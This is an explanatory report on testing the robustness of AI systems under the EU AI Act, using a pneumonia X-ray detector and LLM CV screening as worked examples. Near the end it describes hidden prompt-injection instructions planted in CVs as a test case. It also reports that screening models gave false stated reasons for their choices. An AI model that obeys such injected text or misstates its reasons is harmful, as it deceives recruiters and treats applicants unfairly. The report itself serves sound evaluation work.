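Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether leaving the test corruptions out of training is enough. In a small experiment, they trained models on images with geometric distortions, such as shifts and rotations, and tested them on motion blur. These models had never seen motion blur but handled it much better than a model trained on clean images. The training method overlaid several shifted copies of an image, and the result looks a lot like blur. Training on colour changes didn't help.

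The researchers then measured how similar each corruption was to each training method. They ran images through a classifier before and after each change and recorded how far the change moved the network's internal representation of them. They defined the distance between a corruption and a training method as the gap between the corruption's average effect and the closest effect among many samples from the training method. They trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error was above 0.6, so models generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled something in their training.

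A model can do well on a corruption in the test even if that corruption was rare in its training data. When Mintun and colleagues mixed two corruptions in the training data, error on one of them stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. An assessor should therefore ask whether the company used the test noise in training at all, since even a small amount can produce most of the effect.

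For their main experiment, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found the new set about as hard as the old one, and fixed their selection before looking at any results for the training methods under study. The table shows the error rates for some of these methods:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
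|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost seven eighths of its gain. On ImageNet-C it matched AugMix, which combines a wider range of changes, but on the new corruptions it was four points worse. A team that chose between them by ImageNet-C score would have had no reason to prefer AugMix.

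The new corruptions weren't simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owed their robustness mainly to other things, such as their structure or a larger training set, and three of them did better on the new corruptions than on the old ones. Every training method still beat ordinary training on corruptions it wasn't designed for, so the models had become more robust, though by less than ImageNet-C indicated.

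Mintun and colleagues recommend treating perturbations as a dataset, with separate training, validation and test sets. They consider the four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C too similar to the main ones for this purpose. A dataset of perturbations is tiny by the usual standards of machine learning. A test of 1,000 X-rays with one kind of noise covers many patients but only one perturbation, and adding more X-rays doesn't change that.

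Some recent work follows this advice at least partly. *RESBev* (2026), a paper on the camera systems of self-driving cars, uses five disturbances in training and also reports results on five others. For example, fog is used in training, while snow appears only in the test. But some disturbances in the two sets look closely related, such as lost frames and crashed cameras, which presumably both leave the system without images.

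### Perturbations already in the training data

A company can also train on the test perturbations without knowing it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now learn from huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model has seen such pictures before.

They designed six artificial distortions that are very unlikely to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with image fragments. To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, they trained a large model further on exactly these distortions:

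| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Li and colleagues don't consider this a sensible way to make a model robust, and suspect that the retrained model relies on features a person wouldn't use. But a company facing a test has an obvious incentive to do it, because one round of training on the distortions in the test raised a score by more than 40 points and barely reduced performance on normal images.

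Hospital archives may also contain some of the test perturbations. If many of the training X-rays had been strongly compressed, a compression test would measure how well the detector handles a perturbation it was trained on. The company should search its training data for the test perturbations before describing any of them as new.

### Attacks that miss the weakness

A test against deliberate attacks can also mislead because tuning may produce gradient masking, which disables the attack without making the model safer. Suppose the company rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the detector reads the image. A very slight brightening usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Robust accuracy might then rise from 12% to 80%.

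The detector behind the rounding step is the same as before. A change of 0.03 can still push many pixels to the next brightness level, and an attacker can find which ones by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

Defences of this kind were once very common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. They also developed attacks to get round each form of gradient obfuscation.

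#### Standard attack suites

Researchers responded by standardising the attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), fixes the settings of its four attacks, so nobody can weaken the test by configuring it badly. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. One of the attacks doesn't use gradients, which helps against defences like the rounding step. Two attacks may succeed on different images even if they produce the same robust accuracy. If PGD and a second attack each leave 60 of 100 X-rays correct, but the second succeeds on five that PGD missed, only 55 count as correct when the attacks are combined.

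Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defences and got a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case either. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists more than 120 defended models. For each model, it gives both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any evaluation, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

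Talluri's review of nine sources lists further limits of fixed suites:

- A newer attack did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models.
- TRADES training can produce misleading gradients at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness. Teams adjust exactly these settings when they tune a model.
- Some defences use an image generator to clean each picture before the model classifies it. Their robustness collapsed when researchers calculated the gradients correctly and ran enough random repetitions.
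- When researchers tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models and counted only the worst result, the models did worse than random guessing.

Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models under different ways of limiting the size of a perturbation, and their average and worst-case robustness across these limits differed by 23.5 points. One limit may allow a tiny change to every pixel, while another allows a large change to a few. A model trained against the first kind of change may have no protection against the second.

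Nine sources are a small basis for judging a whole field. A fixed suite is still far better than letting each company choose its own attack. But AutoAttack's settings are public, so a team can tune against it just as it can tune against PGD.

### Do robustness metrics agree with one another?

If a high score on one robustness metric usually came with high scores on the others, tuning to a single metric would be fairly harmless. An article from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a large study of this question. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: identifying animals in photographs, classifying land use in satellite images and finding cancer in tissue samples. They measured five properties:

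- accuracy on ordinary data
- robustness to natural changes, such as a different hospital
- robustness to attacks
- calibration, meaning whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- the ability to detect inputs unlike anything it was built for

Corso and colleagues grouped the models by training method and subtracted each group's average, so that correlations would not merely reflect differences between methods. For every pair of metrics, they then calculated R², the share of the variation in one metric that a straight-line relation with the other can explain. Most values were below 0.2, so we can predict very little about how a model will cope with a new hospital from how well it resists attacks.

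There were a few exceptions. Robustness to natural changes correlated with calibration on all three tasks, and models that were more accurate on ordinary data tended to be slightly less robust to attacks. When the researchers compared natural and artificial changes, robustness to one change only weakly predicted robustness to another, which fits the results of Mintun and colleagues.

The low R² values can understate how well ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a change, because Corso and colleagues divided accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy. On the animal and satellite images, models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy after a change. This relation was much weaker on the cancer images, which came from several hospitals. Of the three tasks, that one is the closest to detecting pneumonia.

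Some training methods improved several metrics together. Combining the answers of several models raised the average of the five scores by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and starting from a large model already trained on other images raised it by about 0.08. In the paper, the best models with non-adversarial data augmentation improved on every metric except ordinary accuracy, and calibration improved the most. CSET's article, however, describes data augmentation as having no clear effect on calibration.

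Other research also suggests that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are loosely connected. Siedel and colleagues report that training for either one brings only limited or selective improvement in the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found an exception. Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against attacks, cut by 41% the rate at which small everyday changes altered a model's answers, even though other researchers had already broken it as a defence.

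CSET concludes that a single testing procedure for reliability would be a mistake, and says the issue will arise in the standards for the EU AI Act. For the pneumonia device, the harmonised standard would then have to specify which kinds of robustness matter for a given use, and a score on noisy images could not measure them all.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Before a detector is tuned on noisy X-rays, a high score on them probably comes from something general, such as reliance on the overall shape of the lungs. After tuning, the score may come from a trick that works only on that noise, and an assessor can't tell from the score which is the case.

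Tests meant to detect false robustness can also become targets. After the failures of 2018, researchers had a checklist of five typical signs that a defence was only hiding its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes how others began to treat a clean result on this checklist as sufficient evidence that a defence was real. But some defences that inject random noise into the network hide their gradients without showing the usual signs.

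The damage can be mild or severe. Mintun and colleagues found that tuning to familiar corruptions still helped a little with unfamiliar ones, so the main harm was an exaggerated score. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one distortion sometimes made a network worse on another. Goodhart's law doesn't predict which will happen to a particular device, so the company has to measure something it didn't tune for.

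### When tuning to the test is sound engineering

It is still reasonable to train a model on the perturbations that the product will meet. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a particular distortion were consistently better than people at recognising images with that distortion. If the company knows what its scanner does to an image, it would be foolish not to use that knowledge in training.

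The case for tuning a model to the perturbations in the test is strongest when the list of perturbations is complete. For example, suppose a factory camera inspects bottles inside a closed box. The lighting is constant, the camera never moves, and its manufacturer specifies the sensor's noise. If the system also rejects images outside these limits and stops the line, the engineers can train on every permitted disturbance and test on the same ones. They should test on new bottles, but they would learn nothing by holding back a kind of noise that the camera can't produce.

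The team should still tune the strength of the training noise, because matching the test noise exactly isn't always best. On a simple artificial dataset, Siedel and colleagues found that the model that did best under light test noise had trained on heavier noise. Under heavy test noise, the best models had trained on the same amount or less.

A team that tunes for certified accuracy can't exploit the peculiarities of a particular attack, because the proof covers every change within its stated range, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a certificate for tiny pixel changes doesn't cover the effects of a patient moving. Verification software can also contain errors. Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs.

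A narrow test can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim. If the company claims only that its detector handles random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, tuning on that noise doesn't make the claim false. The claim becomes misleading if a hospital takes it to cover poor images in general. An X-ray department is also much less controlled than a closed box, since patients move, wires cross the chest and staff choose the wrong exposure.

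### Keeping some perturbations for the final test

The company could divide its perturbations into families, such as noise, blur, exposure and objects covering part of the lung, and reserve whole families for the test. Reserving one kind of noise while tuning on another would repeat the weakness of ImageNet-C's extra corruptions. The company should also base the families on how the product is used instead of taking them from an existing benchmark. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or covered areas, all of which are plausible in X-rays.

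Reserved families lose their value once the developers know them. An assessor could instead publish a list of 30 perturbations and draw three at random for each test. If a team has prepared its model for only ten, the chance that it has prepared for all three is 3%. If it has prepared for 20, the chance is 28%. A team that prepared for all 30 would face no surprises, but its model would also have very broad training, and Mintun and colleagues found that broader methods tended to carry over better to new corruptions.

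The AI Act requires metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance. A random draw seems compatible with this if the assessor fixes the list, the thresholds and the method of drawing beforehand. Under internal control, a separate group within the company could hold the list.

If the claim covers deliberate attacks, the final attack should be stronger than the one used in tuning and should work differently. A team that tunes with five steps of PGD could test with AutoAttack and an attack a specialist designs for this device, counting an X-ray as correct only if the detector gets it right under every attack. The tester should also compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. If noise changes answers that a supposedly strong attack couldn't change, the attack isn't working properly.

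#### Checking artificial changes against real ones

Real images are the best protection against a test that is too artificial, but they are expensive to collect and label. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, investigated how far computer-made changes can replace them. They tested models that label every part of a street scene, first on images with artificial corruptions and then on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night:

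| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that, overall, artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. The individual results are less reassuring, since artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models could also keep their ranking while every score fell below the threshold.

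#### A final test for the pneumonia device

Suppose the company tunes its detector on random noise, as before, and then runs a wider final test on new X-rays. The results might be:

| Test condition | Used in tuning | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | 93% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | No | 84% |
| Blur from movement | No | 76% |
| Wrong exposure | No | 90% |
| Real X-rays from noisy scanners | No | 82% |

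The average of 85% doesn't show the problem with blur. On a large enough sample, the device meets its written requirement of 90% on random noise. The result for real scanners, which matters most to a hospital, is eleven points lower. Part of the gap may come from sicker patients or older equipment, so the company should compare this result with the one for clean X-rays from the same hospitals before attributing the gap to noise.

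The company could sell the device with the narrow claim and publish all five results, although it would still have to justify in the technical file its choice of random noise. It could also add blur and real noisy X-rays to the training data, which would probably produce a better detector. Blur would then be part of the tuning, so the next final test would need a family of perturbations that the developers hadn't seen.

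## Assessing a model that another company trained

A company that bought or downloaded its pneumonia detector, rather than training it, usually can't look up which X-rays the developer used, how many checkpoints it compared or what noise it added. The company still has to show that the finished device is robust, because the AI Act places that duty on the provider of the high-risk system, whoever trained the model.

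How much the missing development history matters depends on the test data. If the company tests the model on X-rays that the supplier has never had, it doesn't need to know how many versions the supplier compared, because a version that scored well by chance on the supplier's data will have no such advantage on these X-rays. If it uses a public collection, it needs much more of the history, since the supplier may have trained on those images or used them to choose the model.

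### Contaminated test data

Test data are contaminated if the model's training data included them or close copies. A model that has memorised an X-ray may still classify it correctly when noise is added, so contamination can inflate robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. The risk is high for language models because suppliers train them on huge amounts of web text, which may include public test sets and their answers.

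A provider can look for contamination in several ways:

- Search the training data for the test items. This gives the best evidence, but few suppliers release their training data, and a search for identical text misses translations and paraphrases.
- Give a language model the first half of a test document and ask it to continue. If it reproduces a long second half word for word, it has almost certainly seen the document. If it doesn't, the provider has learned little, because a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it.
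- Compare old and new test items. Suppose a model picks the better candidate in 92% of 500 pairs of CVs written before its training ended and in 86% of 500 later pairs. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the later pairs might simply be harder. The provider also has to trust the supplier's date.
- Ask the supplier to run the search. The provider must then hand over the test items, which can't stay secret afterwards.

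None of these methods can show that a test set is clean, so it is safer to use data that the supplier could not have had. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 current job adverts and used language models to list the qualifications in each and write a CV that met exactly the required ones. They then removed one to three required qualifications from it or added one to three preferred ones to it, so they knew which of two candidates was better without asking a recruiter. An auditor can repeat the procedure with next month's adverts.

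Generated CVs can contain errors, and the model that writes them can affect the result. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. When two candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o mini chose correctly in 90% of the pairs written by Gemini but only 74% of those written by Claude. On anonymised real CVs from Reddit, the tested models scored nine points lower on average. Those CVs were posted publicly, so some models may have seen them in training.

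A hospital's unpublished X-rays avoid most of these problems. But if the device sends each image to the supplier's servers, running the test gives the supplier the images. The company needs a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the images or training on them. Without that contract, the company should assume that it can use the images only once.

### What the provider and the supplier each have to do

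The provider can't transfer its responsibility for the conformity assessment to the supplier. A company can become a provider without developing anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could well fall under this rule.

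The company that originally sold the system must then cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. But the duty doesn't apply if the original seller clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

If the provider builds a supplier's model into its own system, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The supplier of a free X-ray classifier may therefore have no obligation to answer questions from a company that downloads it.

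Suppliers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have separate documentation duties. According to the European Commission, they must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and give other information to companies that build on the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of an Italian bank to study what this means for a provider. The information for other companies, listed in Annex XII of the Act, leaves out some of what the authorities can see, including the detailed description of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices.

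The list of required information on ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* page begins with the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and its release date. A provider could receive everything on the list and still not know whether its test CVs were in the model's training data. The provider can complain to the Commission if a supplier breaks the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint won't help if the supplier has given what the law requires.

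The rest depends on the contract. The AI Office may publish model terms for such contracts, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not yet done so. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) argues that a provider should be able to request only what it needs for a specific legal duty, and that it can ask for more if the component strongly affects the system's risks. By that standard, the maker of a pneumonia device could request a lot of information about the model that makes the diagnosis. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a project that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others. Suppliers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, and Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check the most sensitive information.

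Device makers have little guidance on models they buy. In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues explain that the industry classes outside software of this kind as "software of unknown provenance", and that the new European and international standards for AI devices do not cover such models. At an industry conference in October 2025, they asked 44 people how to classify a pre-trained model. Only 34% chose that category, while 43% called it an AI component. The poll was small, but it suggests that companies may be applying different controls to the same kind of model.

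### Which supplier evidence can be reused

Schnurr notes that a provider can in principle test the finished system without the supplier's help. The supplier's results are still useful, though mostly for planning the provider's own test:

| Supplier's evidence | How the provider can use it | What the provider still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates of the training data | Rule out test data that the model may have seen | Find other test data |
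| Robustness scores | Choose between models | Measure the finished system |
| Perturbations used in training | Choose different ones for the final test | Run that test |
| Known failure modes | Decide what to test | Check whether they matter for this product |
| Formal proof for this exact model | Use it as direct evidence for the inputs it covers | Check the software around the model |
| Notes on updates | Decide when to test again | Repeat the test |

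A robustness score for a model doesn't automatically apply to a product that contains it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave language models the same task in plain text and in the chat format their developers had tuned them for. In the chat format, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the stronger of two candidates first more often than in plain text (78.1% against 62.2%), and rewritten CVs changed fewer of its decisions (29.6% against 35.7%). Gemma 2 2B was also more accurate in the chat format, but rewritten CVs changed more of its decisions (45.6% against 36.3%). The provider usually chooses the format, so the supplier may have measured the model's robustness in a different format from the one the product uses.

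### Testing with limited access

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between access to a model's outputs, access to its internals, and access to the documents, data and code from its development. A company that downloads a model gets the internals, but these don't show which images the supplier used for training or how many versions the supplier rejected. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the company may see only its outputs.

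A tester needs only the model's outputs to compute metrics based on random noise or natural changes, including probabilistic robustness and randomised smoothing. PGD, estimates of the local slope, curvature measures and formal proofs require the model's internals. A tester without access to these can use attacks that rely on outputs, or run PGD on a similar open model and try the resulting images on the closed one. If these attacks fail, that is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack that used the model's own gradients.

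Some of the remaining metrics can be too expensive to use. Testing 1,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 X-rays takes a million runs, and the supplier may charge for each run.

Testing a language model requires two further adjustments. The tester can't add 0.03 to a word and has to replace the numerical limit on a perturbation with a list of permitted changes, such as rewording a sentence. Many language models also give different answers to the same input on different occasions, so the tester should run the unchanged documents twice. If 3% of the decisions change without any perturbation and 8% change after rewording, rewording isn't responsible for all of the 8%.

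A company with access to a model's internals can also assess it without test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, calculated quality measures from the weights of hundreds of public models. In one series of 19 image classifiers, their best measure correctly ranked about 19 out of 20 pairs by accuracy. This measure could help a company choose between models that it knows little about. But it predicts ordinary accuracy, so a company could not use it to show that a device is robust to noise.

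### Fine-tuning, compression and new hardware

A company that buys a model often changes it. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own data. It may also compress the model to run on a smaller computer, by removing some of its parameters or storing them with fewer digits.

Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's robustness, as training on distorted images did in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues. A supplier's robustness score is therefore no longer valid once the company fine-tunes the model, even if ordinary accuracy improves.

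Compression and new hardware often cause smaller changes, because they mainly affect how precisely the computer calculates. These changes matter most for images the model was nearly undecided on. Suppose the hardware maker guarantees that no class score will move by more than 0.01. Then only images whose top two scores are within 0.02 can get a different answer. If the device classified 920 of 1,000 noisy X-rays correctly, and 12 of those 920 had top scores within 0.02, it will still get at least 908 right. It needs 916 to pass, so the company would have to repeat the test on the new hardware.

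If there is no such guarantee, the company can run both versions on the same noisy X-rays and count the answers that differ. This requires no labels, so the company can use thousands of images. It has to rerun deliberate attacks on the new version, because they are designed to find exactly the images on which a small change matters.

### When the supplier updates the model

Some companies train their own small classifier on the output of a model they bought. The bought model turns each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. If the supplier updates its model, the same input produces different numbers, but the classifier has only been trained on the old ones.

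In March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* how badly a classifier can fail when its input embeddings change. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and obtained embeddings of 896 or 1,024 numbers from two Qwen language models. They trained a simple classifier on 7,000 of the comments, using 1,000 more for validation and 2,000 for testing. They then altered the test embeddings by increasing amounts without changing the classifier.

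They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The results were:

| Size of the change (σ) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 85–90% |
| Below 0.01 | Less than 5% lower |
| 0.028 | 49.75% |
| 0.10 | About 50–52% |

After the classifier had stopped working, its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with a confidence above 80%. A company that monitored only the average confidence would probably have missed the failure.

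The experiment simulated supplier updates by adding noise rather than testing real ones. Random noise with a σ of 0.02 changes each of the embedding's 896 numbers separately, and together these changes rotate the embedding by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues describe the rotation as about 1 degree, which would be right if the whole embedding moved by 0.02 in one direction. The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moves in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift adds the same amount to every comment's score and should leave their order almost unchanged.

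The study therefore doesn't show how often real updates break classifiers, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real changes as an open question. It does show that a classifier can fail while its confidence looks normal. A pneumonia device that combines a bought image model with an in-house classifier could fail in the same way, so the company needs labelled X-rays to check the device after every update.

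The contract should give the company advance notice of updates and let it keep the old version while it tests the new one. Suppose an update changes 35 answers from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right on the 1,000 noisy X-rays. Correct answers fall from 920 to 910, and the device no longer passes. Retraining the classifier on the new embeddings may fix this, but if the company used the old X-rays to find the fault, it needs fresh ones for the next test. It also has to check whether the update counts as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

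### A language model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells recruitment software that uses another company's language model. The model scores each CV against the job advert, and recruiters see the applicants in order of their scores. Here, robustness means that the order doesn't change when only the presentation of the CVs changes.

Chen and Xiao tested this with 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote each CV with bullet points and then made four more versions: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of an AI writing assistant, and one with the jumbled text that software can produce when it reads a PDF. A program rejected versions that lost a required fact or added a skill. The models scored every CV separately, and Chen and Xiao counted how often the order of two candidates changed:

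| System | Stronger candidate ranked first | Decisions changed by presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Keyword matching was the most stable because the new versions kept most of the keywords, but it was poor at finding the stronger candidate. Like the device that always outputs "no pneumonia", it shows that stability is of little use without a minimum accuracy.

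The language models were small, and larger ones may do better. The count also includes pairs of equally good candidates, so a tie that became a narrow preference counted as a changed decision. But Chen and Xiao gave both candidates in a pair the same style. In a real pool, one applicant may use an AI writing assistant while another doesn't, and a test of the software should include such mixed pairs.

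For its own test, the company could use these changes:

| Change to the CV | Correct response | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or layout | Same order | Whether the facts are still the same |
| Jumbled text from a PDF | Same order | Whether a recruiter could still read it |
| A name that suggests another gender or ethnic group | Same order | Nothing, for most jobs |
| Typing errors | Same order for most jobs | Whether spelling matters for this job |
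| A required qualification removed | Lower score | Whether the job really requires it |
| Hidden instructions to the model | No advantage for the applicant | What to do with the application |

The last change is a deliberate attack. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) found that such insertions worked best at the end of a CV and that some models were much more vulnerable to them than others.

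The company also needs independent pairs. Chen and Xiao used each candidate in several pairs, so one unusual CV could affect many results. If the company uses each candidate only once and wants to show that presentation changes fewer than 5% of decisions, it can allow at most 38 changes in 1,000 pairs.

People have to check some of the test material, because a program can't catch every change of meaning. "Led a team of five" and "worked in a team of five" contain nearly the same words but describe different experience. Someone who knows the job should read a random sample of the rewritten CVs before seeing the model's scores.

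Recruiters also have to make close decisions. Castleman and colleagues allowed models to decline to choose between two candidates, which was the correct response when both were equally qualified. Most of the nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, picked a candidate in more than a tenth of these pairs. Some models' stated reasons were false, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. When one candidate was clearly better, most models' mistakes were refusals to choose, which took up a recruiter's time but didn't by themselves reject a good applicant.

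Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they will tell recruiters that a difference between two scores isn't statistically meaningful. The software could show such candidates as tied and leave the choice to the recruiter. Before the test, the company would have to set the largest score difference that counts as a tie. It would also have to report how many pairs were tied, because software that called every pair a tie would never change a decision.
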